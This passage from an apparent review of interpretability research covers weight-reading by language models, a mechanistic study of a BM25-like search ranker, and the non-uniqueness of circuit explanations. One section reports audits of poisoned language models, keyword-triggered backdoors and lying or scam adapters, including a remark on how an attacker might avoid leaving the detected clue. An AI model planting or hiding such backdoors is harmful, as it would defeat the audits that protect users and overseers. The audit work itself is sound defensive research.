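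In this second round, Opus 5.5 was right in all seven answers that mentioned unused inputs and wrong in the other 21. In one answer, it reasoned that an unused input gets no gradient, so its weights should still have their exact initial pattern. It counted six inputs in use and correctly concluded that the task was Acrobot. The heatmaps work because of the same fact about unused inputs, but here the model used it to correct a misleading first impression.

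Kundu also included ten untrained networks, and Opus 5.5 recognised all of them as untrained, so it doesn't name a task for just any list of numbers. This control is fairly easy, though, because standard starting weights stay within known limits. A shuffled network contains trained values in the wrong places, and Opus 5.5 didn't notice that Ahmed had shuffled one.

Reordering the hidden units, which leaves a network's outputs unchanged, made little difference on the Atari networks (6 of 8 correct). Kundu considers this control close to trivial. The total size of an input's weights doesn't depend on the order of the units, so a model that only picks out inputs with large total weights would pass it.

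### Audits from the weights alone

Language models that read weights would be most useful for checking a network that is too risky to run. Goworek and colleagues trained pairs of small language models, with 190 million parameters each, and poisoned one model in each pair so that a certain keyword made it produce gibberish. They told Astra that one of the two was poisoned and asked which. Astra could open the weight files but couldn't run any code.

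They also tested adapters, which are small sets of weights that change how an existing model behaves. Two adapters had harmful personas, one that always lies and one that runs a scam, and two had harmless ones. In a harder version, the harmful adapter behaved normally until a keyword appeared. The last column gives the probability that guessing would do at least as well.

| What Astra had to find | Correct | By guessing |
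| --- | --- | --- |
| Model poisoned throughout training | 10 of 10 | 0.1% |
| Model poisoned by extra training afterwards | 7 of 10 | 17% |
| Adapter with a harmful persona | 23 of 32 | 1% |
| Adapter with a hidden keyword | 30 of 64 | 73% |

These probabilities make the successes look more general than they are. The ten runs in the first row all used the same two models, so they show that Astra reliably picks the right one of that pair, but not how often it would succeed with other poisoned models. Similarly, two harmful and two harmless adapters allow only four pairs.

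Astra never found the keyword or described the harmful behaviour. In the model poisoned throughout training, it detected trained input weights for some reserved tokens, which almost never appear in ordinary text. The same weights looked untrained in the clean model. Astra identified these tokens as the keyword, but they probably came from the gibberish, which Goworek and colleagues had drawn from the whole vocabulary. Once again, the clue showed which inputs had occurred in training. An attacker could probably avoid leaving this clue by making the gibberish from ordinary words.

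The model poisoned afterwards was the clean model with a little extra training, so the two differed only by small changes spread over all the weights. Astra mostly concluded, wrongly, that the poisoned model had learned to stop writing early.

Goworek and colleagues did all of this in three days and ran most tests only a few times. Astra and Opus 5.5 also wrote most of the code for the study, and nobody has independently reviewed it. The team still considers the audit results exciting and expects models with programming tools to do better.

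### Reading weights with tools

In the original experiments, Astra named the games from printed numbers but used Python when working on language models. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, complained that the post blurs this difference.

Tools seem to help a language model most when it knows what to look for. Kundu gave Opus 5.5 three pairs of language models. In each pair, one model had learned to answer correctly and the other to repeat whatever answer the user suggested. Opus 5.5 could compute with the weights but not run the models, and it picked the sycophantic model in all six attempts. In a similar test by Takehi and colleagues, Astra had failed all four attempts. But Kundu used only three pairs, and guessing would get all three right one time in eight.

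Opus 5.5 reasoned that a sycophantic model has to copy the user's suggestion, so it used the value and output matrices to measure how strongly each attention head copies answer labels such as "A" and "B". Kundu notes that training on such labels made the difference unusually easy to see. In the poisoning audit, Astra had neither code nor a description of the behaviour it was looking for.

Opus 5.5 also analysed three small language models whose input and output layers Kundu had removed. In all 15 runs, the attention heads it named as copying earlier text included the one that Kundu's measurements had identified. It also said in every run that the model had been trained on English, although one had been trained on Python code and another on Japanese written in Latin letters.

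In the most widely reported result from Takehi and colleagues, Astra repaired Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model that often got stuck in loops while reasoning about maths problems. Astra traced the loops to one direction in the model's internal signals and removed that direction by editing 0.016% of the weights. The model's score on a maths test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Astra could use Python and could run the model a limited number of times.

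Kundu repeated the experiment with Opus 5.5, and the score rose from 6.7% to between 51.4% and 58.1%. Opus 5.5 changed the output stage instead of that internal direction. It made the choice of words more random and adjusted the probabilities of "Wait" and of the marker that ends the model's reasoning. Two different edits gave similar improvements, so a better score doesn't confirm the explanation behind an edit.

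Two benchmarks give a more favourable picture overall. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) includes ten tasks that require reading weights without running the network. GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.928 out of 1 on these tasks and Opus 5.5 scored 0.744. Some of the tasks, such as naming a training environment, resemble the ones above, so familiar templates may have helped. Five other tasks require working out whether a network has a skill that something is blocking or never learned it. Opus 5.5 scored 0.492 on these, about the same as guessing, and GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.260.

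Faro, Lopardo and colleagues (2026), in *Bench the Weights*, put two or three bugs into each of 42 trained networks with up to 230 million parameters. An AI agent had 25 minutes and 50 runs of the network to improve it, without knowing that anybody had tampered with it. GPT-6.2 Astra recovered 80% of the lost performance on average, while most models recovered between 10% and 38%. The agents usually located the bugs, but they often undid a correct edit because it had not yet improved the score. Because these are ordinary trained networks, the result is good evidence that agents can find weights that don't belong, though they can do this without explaining what the rest of the network computes.

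## Testing a match by intervening on the network

Researchers can test an explanation of how a network works by using the explanation to predict how the network will respond to a change, then making the change. In one of the most complete attempts, *Pathway to Relevance*, Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025) study a search ranker, a network that scores how well a document answers a query. They argue that it computes a version of BM25, a formula that search engines have used since the 1990s.

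The ranker, MiniLM-L-12, has 12 layers of 12 attention heads and about 33 million parameters. It is a cross-encoder, so it reads the query and the document together as one text. This text starts with a special token, called the scoring token here because a small classifier computes the score from its final signals.

### What BM25 computes

BM25 gives a document $d$ a score for a query $q$ by adding up one term for each query word $t$:

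$$\sum_{t \in q} \text{IDF}(t)\,\frac{\text{TF}(t,d)\,(k_1+1)}{\text{TF}(t,d) + k_1\left(1 - b + b\,\frac{|d|}{\text{avgdl}}\right)}$$

Term frequency (TF) is how often the word occurs in the document. Inverse document frequency (IDF) measures the word's rarity. A simple version is the logarithm of the ratio of all documents to those containing the word. The constant $k_1$ controls saturation, the effect by which each further occurrence adds less than the one before. The constant $b$ controls how much the formula penalises a document whose length $|d|$ is above the average, avgdl.

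Suppose that 100 of a million documents contain "Wellesley" and 50,000 contain "college". Their IDFs are about 9.2 and 3.0. With $k_1 = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, the query "Wellesley college" gives these scores:

| Document | "Wellesley" | "college" | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average length, "Wellesley" once, "college" twice | 9.2 × 1 = 9.2 | 3.0 × 1.33 = 4.0 | 13.2 |
| Same counts, twice the average length | 9.2 × 0.80 = 7.4 | 3.0 × 1.14 = 3.4 | 10.8 |
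| Average length, "college" ten times | 0 | 3.0 × 1.82 = 5.5 | 5.5 |

BM25 counts exact matches only. In the version that Lu and colleagues attribute to the ranker, related words count as partial matches.

### Documents that differ in one property

Lu and colleagues started with about 10,000 pairs of a query and a document from MS MARCO, a collection of web searches. They then edited the documents to change one property at a time:

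| Property | Original | Edit | Prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Term frequency | "Quebec is a small city in Canada." | Add "Quebec." | Higher score |
| Related words | The same | Add "Toronto." | Higher score, unlike in plain BM25 |
| Saturation | "It is in Canada. It is fun." | Replace "It" with "Quebec", one sentence at a time | Each change adds less |
| Length | "Quebec is in Canada." | Add irrelevant sentences | Lower score |

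The hypothesis would have failed if an extra query word had not raised the ranker's score. Extra query words don't always raise a ranker's score. In *Reproducing and Extending Causal Insights Into Term Frequency Computation in Neural Rankers*, van Marken and Petcu (2025) studied TAS-B, a six-layer ranker that reads the query and the document separately. Adding one more copy of a query word, instead of a filler word, would never lower a BM25 score, but it lowered TAS-B's score in about 8% of pairs at first and in 39% once the document already had ten added copies.

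They were repeating a 2024 study of TAS-B by Chen, Merullo and Eickhoff, which was also the source of Lu and colleagues' base documents. The study's code had put the filler word, which keeps the two versions equally long, in the wrong place. With the filler in the right place, three attention heads instead of four appeared to carry term frequency.

The queries in these data are also not typical. Chen, Merullo and Eickhoff kept the 100 queries for which the extra word changed TAS-B's scores most, with 100 documents each. That makes 10,000 pairs, so Lu and colleagues probably used the same ones. Such pairs are good for finding heads that respond to query words, but the ranker may appear to rely on those words more than it does in ordinary searches.

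### Tracing the extra word to the score

An interchange intervention, as in the example with the adding networks, copies one part's value from another run and lets everything after it respond. Path patching is a narrower version that measures the direct effect of one part, the sender, on another, the receiver. It takes four runs:

1. Run the ranker on the original document and store the output of every part.
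2. Do the same with the edited document.
3. Run the original again with the sender's output from the edited document. Hold everything else at its stored value, except the receiver, and record the receiver's new value.
4. Run the original with this new value in the receiver and measure how far the score moves.

Suppose the original document scores 2.0 and the edited one scores 3.0. If the fourth run gives a score of 2.4, this route accounts for 40% of the effect of the extra word.

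Lu and colleagues worked backwards from the score, first looking for heads that affect it directly, then making those heads the receivers and looking for their senders. In the table, 10.1 means head 1 of layer 10, counting from 0.

| Heads | Send to | Attention pattern |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10.1, 10.4, 10.7, 10.10 | The score | From the scoring token to query words; 10.1 prefers rare words and 10.10 common ones |
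| 8.10, 9.11 | The four heads above | From all query words to the one or two rarest |
| 13 "matching heads" in layers 0 to 8 | Both groups above | Between identical words and, more weakly, related ones |

The effects of adding an extra "Quebec" and an extra "Toronto" were almost perfectly correlated across heads at the last step (0.99) and strongly correlated one step earlier (0.83). If the two edits had acted through different heads, it would have meant that the ranker has no single count of exact and related matches, contrary to the hypothesis. *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25* (2025), the first version of the paper, gave 1.0 for the earlier step.

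The heads might also have carried the signal without attending to matches. To check this, Lu and colleagues correlated the attention between words with the similarity of the words' embeddings. The correlation averaged 0.50 for the matching heads and 0.13 for the others.

These results support word matching more than they support BM25. Any ranker that uses word matches has to carry information about the extra "Quebec" from the document to the score, and path patching would find the route. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that heads 8.10 and 9.11 even depart from the BM25 formula, which weighs each query word separately.

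The search also covered only attention heads. The feed-forward (MLP) layers between them stay fixed in the third run, so the search misses signals that pass from one head to another through these layers. Lu and colleagues list the layers among the things their account may be missing.

### Removing the matching heads

Ablation means removing part of a network to see what changes. Lu and colleagues replaced the output of each matching head with its average over many inputs, so it no longer depended on the text. The mean score fell from 5.146 to −4.394 for documents with an extra query word, and from −1.998 to −4.611 for documents with an extra related word. If the scores had hardly moved, the heads would have been carrying a signal that the ranker's scores don't depend on.

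The fall is large, but the experiment has no control with randomly chosen heads. Removing 13 other heads from the same layers might also cause a large fall, and random heads did surprisingly well in Timkey and Linzen's test of subject heads in GPT-2 small.

Besides low scores, the hypothesis predicts that a ranker without matching heads will no longer distinguish an exact match from a related word. Removing the heads did shrink the gap between the two sets of documents, from 7.1 points to 0.2. However, a broken ranker that gives every document about −4.5 would also produce a small gap. Checking whether the remaining network still responds to anything else in the document could separate the two explanations.

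*How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?* (Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that these particular heads matter. It covers three rankers, including the same MiniLM, on ten datasets. The method gradually turns a blank input into the real one and scores each head by how its changes affect the ranker's preference for a relevant document over an irrelevant one. Eight of MiniLM's ten most important heads are among the 13 matching heads, compared with about one expected if ten heads were picked at random.

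The same study shows how an ablation can go wrong. In every layer, Vast and colleagues stopped the scoring token from receiving information from any other token. This should have left the ranker with no information about the document, yet it kept around 80% of its performance. The reason is probably that they set the attention weights to zero after the softmax step, as they point out.

For example, suppose the scoring token's exponentiated attention score for itself is 2, and its exponentiated scores for all other tokens add up to 6 in one document and 2 in another. Its attention to itself is then 2/8 = 0.25 in the first and 2/4 = 0.5 in the second. Setting the other weights to zero after the softmax doesn't change these two numbers, so the scoring token still receives a signal that depends on the document. Removing the other scores before the softmax would make its attention to itself 1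 in both documents, which would remove that dependence.

### Saturation and length

To test for saturation, Lu and colleagues measured how much attention a query word received as it appeared more often in the document. In most matching heads, attention rose sharply with the first occurrence and only slightly after that, as BM25 predicts.

This test was easy to pass, because softmax produces a curve of the same form. In a document of average length, BM25 saturates as $n/(n+k_1)$, where $n$ is the number of times the word occurs. A head that divides its attention between $n$ copies of a word and everything else gives the copies a share of $n/(n+c)$, as in the counting rules for GPT-2 small. A linear increase would have been evidence against BM25, but a head that attends to repeated words is unlikely to produce one.

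Lu and colleagues predicted that attention to matching words would fall as they added irrelevant sentences, but in this length test it rose. Although the main text says it fell, the appendix and its plot show attention rising for both matching and other words, as does the first version of the paper.

Because the score still falls, they interpret the rise as a sign that attention mixes several signals, which the ranker later separates. That may be right, but a prediction that fits both a fall and a rise hasn't been tested. The evidence shows that irrelevant text lowers the score, but not that the matching heads apply BM25's length penalty.

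### Editing a word's rarity

BM25 also weights each word by its rarity, measured as inverse document frequency (IDF). Lu and colleagues looked for this information in the embedding matrix, which has a row of numbers for each of the ranker's 30,522 tokens. Singular value decomposition rewrites the matrix as a sum of simpler matrices, each the product of a column and a row, ordered from largest to smallest. The column from the largest matrix, which they call $U_0$, has one number per token. These numbers have a correlation of −0.71 with the tokens' IDF in MS MARCO, so rarer tokens tend to have lower numbers.

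A correlation near zero would have ruled out $U_0$ as the place where the ranker stores rarity, but a correlation of −0.71 doesn't show that the ranker uses $U_0$ as a measure of rarity. To test whether it does, the researchers made two documents for the query "computer science department number", one repeating "computer" and the other repeating "science". They scored both documents, changed the entry for "computer" in $U_0$, and scored them again.

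Making "computer" look rarer raised the score of the "computer" document more than the other document's score. Making it look more common had the opposite effect, with small reversals at some edit sizes. In head 10.1, attention from the scoring token to the edited word changed in the same direction. It would have been evidence against the hypothesis if neither score had changed, or if both had changed equally.

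I find this the most convincing of the experiments, because both the number to change and the direction the score should move followed from the hypothesis before the test. Its main weakness is the size of the edits. Lu and colleagues multiplied the entry by up to 40, which probably takes it far outside the range of values for real words. The documents were also just one word repeated. Lu and colleagues didn't report edits of the same size in other directions of the embedding. If any large change to a word's embedding increases the attention on that word, the score would rise for reasons unrelated to rarity.

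They also used the edit to make the ranker safer. In 17,537 cases, inserting an offensive word into a document had raised its score. After they reduced the word's apparent rarity, the ranker placed the document with the offensive word below the original in 80% of these cases. As with the repairs to Qwen, the edit can be useful even if the explanation behind it is wrong.

### Rebuilding the ranker's scores

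If the ranker combines these parts as BM25 does, a simple formula that uses them should reproduce its scores. For each query word $i$, Lu and colleagues took its number $u_i$ from $U_0$ and a matching score $m_i$, a weighted sum of the word's attention to the document in the 13 matching heads. They then fitted a linear model to three quantities per word:

$$-u_i, \qquad m_i, \qquad -u_i\,m_i$$

The third is the counterpart of BM25's product of rarity and term frequency. On held-out pairs with queries of up to five tokens, the model's correlation with the ranker's scores was 0.82, compared with 0.42 for BM25. The model therefore explained about 67% of the variance in those scores, and BM25 about 18%. A correlation no higher than BM25's would have meant that the parts had little to do with the score.

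BM25 is at a disadvantage in this comparison. The linear model takes its inputs from inside the ranker and has many coefficients fitted to the ranker's own scores, whereas BM25 has only $k_1$ and $b$ to adjust. A fairer comparison would use a linear model of the same size with ordinary word counts and IDFs as inputs.

The fitted coefficients would show whether the formula resembles BM25, but Lu and colleagues don't publish them. In BM25, only the product matters, and it counts equally wherever the word stands in the query. The linear model can also use rarity and matching separately, and it can weight the first query word differently from the fourth. It might therefore reach 0.82 by adding rarity and matching instead of multiplying them. Fitting it again without the product would show how much the product contributes. (The coefficients of single heads would be hard to interpret in any case,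 because heads that find the same matches have correlated scores.)

Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the ranker may implement other term-matching formulas, such as TF-IDF, which multiplies term frequency by rarity without saturation or a length penalty. They chose BM25 because it is well known and earlier studies had found similar signals in such rankers.

They then extended the test to 12 further datasets, which they pooled. They sorted the queries by length, fitted a new model for each length, and report a median correlation of 0.84 across lengths. Because they fitted new models, this did not test whether the first model carries over to new data.

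Correlations over many queries can also mislead, as in the comparison of language models' log-odds. The first quantity, $-u_i$, is the same for every document, so it can help predict which queries get high scores but not which document should come first. The rank correlation within queries is more informative, and the linear models still have a clear lead on it, with a median of 0.76 compared with 0.46 for BM25.

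### Why 88% is less than it seems

Lu and colleagues also measured how well each method ranks documents, using NDCG@10, which gives more credit for relevant documents nearer the top of the first ten results. A perfect order scores 1. They report 88.4% "alignment" between the linear models and the ranker, which is roughly the ratio of the mean scores. They also fitted models to random numbers as a control. The last two columns below are calculated from their means.

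| Method | Mean NDCG@10 | Share of the ranker's score | Share of the ranker's lead over random features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ranker | 0.510 | 100% | 100% |
| BM25 | 0.527 | 103% | 111% |
| Linear models | 0.451 | 88% | 63% |
| Random features | 0.350 | 69% | 0% |

Random features reach 69% because the test only reorders the ten documents that BM25 ranks highest. If one of them is relevant, it stays in the top ten in any order and scores $1/\log_2(r+1)$ at rank $r$, which is 0.5 for third place and 0.29 for tenth. A random order would average about 0.45 on such queries. The meaningful range of scores therefore starts well above zero, and the linear models recover 63% of the ranker's lead over random features.

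A ratio of quality scores doesn't measure whether two methods agree, because they can rank equally well while putting different documents first. By this ratio, BM25, at 103%, is closer to the ranker than the linear models are, but by every correlation it is much further away.

Random features are more useful as a control for the correlations. Their median correlation with the ranker's scores was 0.0005, so the linear models didn't reach 0.84 just by having many coefficients. But random numbers contain no information about the text, so a harder control would use the attention of 13 other heads, which may also reflect matches and document length.

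The same problem affects ablations that report the share of performance kept. In *Understanding Matching Mechanisms in Cross-Encoders* (2025), an earlier paper by Vast and colleagues, a ranker scored 0.81 and a random order scored 0.48. When they prevented the document's words from attending to one another, the ranker's score fell to 0.67. It kept 83% of its original score but only 58% of its lead over a random order.

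### Where rankers depart from BM25

Lu and colleagues used BM25's top ten documents, which left out many of the documents on which a ranker and BM25 disagree. Rau and Kamps (2022) had a BERT cross-encoder reorder BM25's top 1,000 documents in *How Different are Pre-trained Transformers for Text Ranking?* Only 33% of the cross-encoder's top ten were also in BM25's top ten.

They also intervened on the documents. In one test, they masked every word that wasn't in the query, and in another, they masked only the query words.

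| What the cross-encoder sees | NDCG@10 |
| --- | --- |
| Whole document | 0.693 |
| Document without the query words | 0.499 |
| Query words only | 0.317 |
| BM25 on the whole document | 0.496 |

A network that computed plain BM25 would do well with only the query words and fail without them, but the cross-encoder did the opposite. Related words may explain part of its success without exact matches, but not its low score with only the query words. That low score is probably due partly to the masking, since documents full of masks are unlike anything in its search training data. This was also a different model from the one Lu and colleagues studied.

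A 12-layer MiniLM ranker can also do worse than BM25 on specialised text. In *Benchmarking Literature Retrieval for a Model Organism* (2026), it made BM25's results worse on 1,656 biology queries. For "DymA localizes to the phagosome and the cleavage furrow", BM25 placed the right article second, and the ranker moved it down to 60th. BM25 gives a rare name like "DymA" a large weight. MiniLM's vocabulary probably splits the name into pieces that also occur in common words, which may be why the ranker gives the match less weight.

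The 2026 study by Vast and colleagues suggests that MiniLM detects signs that a document is irrelevant. They took a query with an unrelated document, blocked all attention except the scoring token's attention to itself, and raised that attention from 0 to 1. The predicted relevance also rose (a correlation of 0.92), as if the score were high by default and lowered by evidence of irrelevance in the text. Some heads in the last layers also attend more from the query to the document when the document is irrelevant. In BM25, by contrast, each match adds to the score and only document length reduces it. However, the scoring-token experiment used only one query-document pair.

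Larger rankers may work differently. Vast and colleagues cite a probing study of rankers built from large language models, which could detect the share of query words that a document contains inside the models, but not a BM25 score. In *The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning*, Perlman, Nijasure and Allan (2026) studied how training on search data changed a language model with 7 billion parameters. Attention to identical words mostly fell, especially from layer 11 on. Attention to rare words rose in layers 8 to 19, and attention from the document to the query rose in layers 8 to 22. Matches may still matter after this training, because the original language model may have attended to repeated words more than a ranker needs to.

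Perlman and colleagues' ablations avoid one weakness of removing heads by resetting the attention weights of chosen layers to their values before the search training. The network loses what those layers had learned but stays otherwise intact. Training raised NDCG from 0.199 to 0.911. When the network kept its new attention weights in only six neighbouring layers between layers 10 and 18, NDCG still rose by more than 0.4. But all the feed-forward layers also kept their new weights, so some of that gain may come from them. The right baseline would be a network with the new feed-forward weights and none of the new attention weights.

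## Checking whether a different rule fits equally well

The search ranker passed several tests based on BM25, but a simpler formula such as TF-IDF might have passed most of them too. Tests single out one rule only if the other candidates fail them. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the data, under given assumptions, fit only one value of it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable. They used networks small enough for a computer to check every candidate explanation.

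### Every explanation of a tiny network

The main example from Méloux and colleagues is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each and one output. They searched it in two ways, one for each approach researchers usually take.

In the circuit-first search, the researchers tried every subnetwork, or circuit, and kept those that still gave the right answers with everything else removed. They then looked for ways to read each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. A reading passed if they could divide each unit's activations into "0" and "1" in a way that matched the unit's gate.

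The algorithm-first search started with formulas for XOR, such as "A or B, but not both", and looked for groups of units that might hold the intermediate results. A match passed only if interchange interventions on those units always changed the output as the formula predicted.

The circuit-first search found 85 circuits with an average of 536 interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations in total. The algorithm-first search tried only two formulas and found 159 ways to place them in the network, including at least one for each formula. In another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues tried all 56 formulas up to a certain depth, and four passed the intervention test.

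As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. Networks that had to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations, though the decline levelled off at four gates.

### What the large counts include

These numbers exaggerate the problem somewhat. Adding a harmless connection to a working circuit produces another working circuit, and the circuit-first search counts both. Many readings of the same circuit also differ very little. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of one circuit from the second network. In four of them, the last two hidden units hold the same values, which are XOR (call this unit Q) and its opposite (P). Only the gate at the output differs:

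| Output gate | If P and Q are both 1 | If P and Q are both 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Q | 1 | 0 |
| Not P | 0 | 1 |
| Q and not P | 0 | 0 |
| Q or not P | 1 | 1 |

P and Q always have opposite values, so the four gates agree on every input that the network can receive. Setting both units to 1 and then both to 0 would distinguish the gates. The 24 readings reduce to six if two readings count as the same when they give every unit the same value on every input.

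Some of the remaining differences come from converting activations to 0 or 1. Suppose a unit outputs 0.9 when neither input is on, 0.4 when one is on and 0 when both are on. If values above 0.6 count as 1, the unit computes "neither". If values above 0.2 count as 1, it computes "not both". Both rules are correct but incomplete, because the unit encodes how many inputs are on.

Even so, four formulas passed the intervention test, which is less prone to this weakness. The problem also occurs beyond XOR. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers alone.

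### The clock and the pizza

The best-known rival explanations concern modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 on a 12-hour dial. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out from a small transformer's weights that it puts the numbers on a circle and adds their angles, a method later called the clock algorithm. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) then described a different method in *The Clock and the Pizza*, which they called the pizza algorithm.

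The clock and pizza algorithms both place the number $a$ on a circle at the angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/p$, $p$ is the number of hours on the dial, and $k$ is a whole number that sets the spacing between neighbours. To add the two angles, the clock algorithm has to multiply the points' coordinates, which attention can do. The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two points. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the line identifies the sum. This algorithm needs only averages and absolute values, which ReLU units can compute.

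The two algorithms give each possible answer $c$ these scores:

$$\text{Clock: } \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big) \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

The only difference is the factor in front, which depends on how far apart the inputs are. On a 12-hour dial with $k = 1$, $w$ is 30 degrees. Here are three pairs that all add up to 8:

| Inputs | Clock: score for 8 | Clock: score for 9 | Pizza: score for 8 | Pizza: score for 9 |
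| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 and 4 | 1 | 0.87 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 2 and 6 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 1 and 7 | 1 | 0.87 | 0 | 0 |

For the first two pairs, both algorithms choose 8. But 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the dial, and the pizza algorithm can't single out the right answer. Networks avoid this problem by using several circles with different values of $k$. We can therefore distinguish the algorithms by their scores but not by accuracy alone.

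Zhong and colleagues used a dial with 59 numbers. In a network with attention fixed to be equal everywhere, they kept one circle and removed the rest of the embeddings. The pizza formula then explained 99% of the variance in the outputs, and the clock formula explained 75%. The two formulas are so similar that the clock formula would explain about 80% of the variance in the outputs of a perfect pizza network. Without the pizza formula for comparison, the 75% might have looked like decent support for the clock.

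In a network with ordinary attention, the score of the right answer didn't depend on the distance between the inputs in this way, which fits the clock. Zhong and colleagues also trained networks that mixed learned and equal attention, and found a sharp transition from pizza to clock as the share of learned attention rose. These results cover only networks that arranged the numbers in circles. All of their one-layer networks solved the task, but only 34% arranged the numbers this way.

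### A pizza network with clock-like outputs

In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied another network with equal attention, which should therefore be a pizza network. However, the clock formula fit its complete outputs better, with an $R^2$ of 0.98 compared with 0.86 for the pizza formula.

They traced this to a weaker second signal in each neuron, usually at twice the main frequency. It adds a term proportional to

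$$-\cos\big(w(a-b)\big)\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

which raises the score of the right answer where the pizza algorithm is weakest. If this term has a weight of 0.3, for example, the right answer's scores for the three pairs above change from 1, 0.50 and 0 to 0.70, 0.65 and 0.30. The scores are now more even, as they would be for a clock.

Zhong and colleagues had noticed extra circles with the same effect but thought they mattered little for the final predictions. Keeping only one circle removes the extra ones, which may partly explain why the pizza formula fitted so well. Both formulas are partly right about Yip and colleagues' network, since the pizza formula describes its main computation and the clock formula better describes its complete output.

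### One procedure or two

Two papers from 2025 argue that the clock and the pizza are not really different algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) compares both to the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, if a whole number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10.

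A dial with 59 numbers doesn't divide into smaller dials like this, so McCracken and colleagues propose an approximate version. In their version, each neuron is active for a group of answers that are close together on its circle. Circles with different frequencies group the answers differently, and only the right answer is in every active neuron's group. The clock and the pizza would then be two implementations of the same procedure.

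Their evidence is that neurons in clock networks, pizza networks and simpler networks all have activity that rises and falls in waves as the inputs change. They also proved that a number of frequencies proportional to the logarithm of the dial's size is enough to separate the right answer clearly from the others. The number of frequencies in the trained networks closely followed a logarithmic curve.

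This description is easier to match than either formula because it doesn't specify how the network combines the two inputs. The number of frequencies also depends on training. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, trained transformers on a dial with 53 numbers and continued training them long after they had solved the task. With a constant penalty on large weights, the transformers kept adding frequencies until they had nearly all 26 possible ones.

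In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained, grouped the neurons by frequency and plotted their inputs. A clock should produce a ring because it adds angles, and a pizza should produce a filled disc of midpoints. Both networks produced a disc, and two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variance.

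The team compared hundreds of newly trained networks. With either kind of attention, most neurons responded most strongly when the two inputs were equal or close. A network that received the two numbers side by side, without attention, produced a different shape, so the test can detect a difference. The team concluded that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

That conclusion depends on the measurements, because their theorem assumes that a neuron's input is a wave in $a$ plus a wave in $b$, which already excludes the clock. Two networks can also share a disc in the first layer but differ elsewhere. Zhong and colleagues had measured how similarly the output responds to small changes in each of the two inputs. The similarity was 99% in their pizza network and 33% in their clock network, and a shared disc doesn't explain this difference.

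### Whether an explanation has to be unique

These results are a problem for claims to have found *the* algorithm a network runs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that such a claim requires evidence that singles out one algorithm. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't always help. In one of the paper's examples, a symmetry of the model turns one of two minimal explanations into the other, so neither is simpler.

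Several explanations can also be true together if they describe different levels. For modular addition, one explanation is that the network narrows down the answer with several circles, another is that it finds midpoints, and a third is how its neurons turn midpoints into scores. Yip and colleagues give an explanation of the third kind, in which each neuron contributes a thin rectangle to the area under a curve, and the total is within 3–5% of the exact area. The clock and pizza formulas, however, conflict because they give different scores for 1 and 7.

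Méloux and colleagues also discuss the pragmatic view that an explanation only has to predict the network's behaviour or help control it. They cite a dispute about a method for finding where a network stores a variable. Critics showed that the method's interventions can activate pathways that are normally dormant, and its defenders replied that it still predicts and controls the output. That may be enough for editing a network, but it is riskier for working out what the network will do with unfamiliar inputs, since rules that agree on every tested input may disagree there. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that tests of usefulness also need a control comparison and an estimate of uncertainty.

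### Rival circuits in language models

Exhaustive searches are possible in language models if they cover only a few parts of the model. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest sets of attention heads that carry the answer "Mary" when a model completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". A set passed if interchange interventions on it changed the answer as expected more than 90% of the time.

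GPT-2 small needed three heads. Five models with the same design, differing from one another only in their random starting point, needed two each, and in each model exactly one pair among all 144 heads passed. Requiring the smallest set can therefore narrow the candidates to one circuit in a given model, though this shows where the answer passes through the model, not how the model computes it. In 30 small recurrent networks that all solved another task perfectly, the smallest set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

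He and colleagues also calculated how many interventions it takes to confirm a claim such as "three heads are enough". The number grows with the inverse square of the distance from the threshold, so a set of heads that passes by 2 percentage points needs about 25 times as many interventions as one that passes by 10. They confirmed 220 of 223 claims in seven newer language models.

Other studies differ on how interchangeable rival circuits are. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found circuits with different parts that did the same job in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. In *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), circuits found with different but defensible methods were not interchangeable.

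*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in pretrained models. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. Setting neurons to zero also led to completely different conclusions about them than replacing their values with ones from other inputs.

### Testing whether two networks work alike

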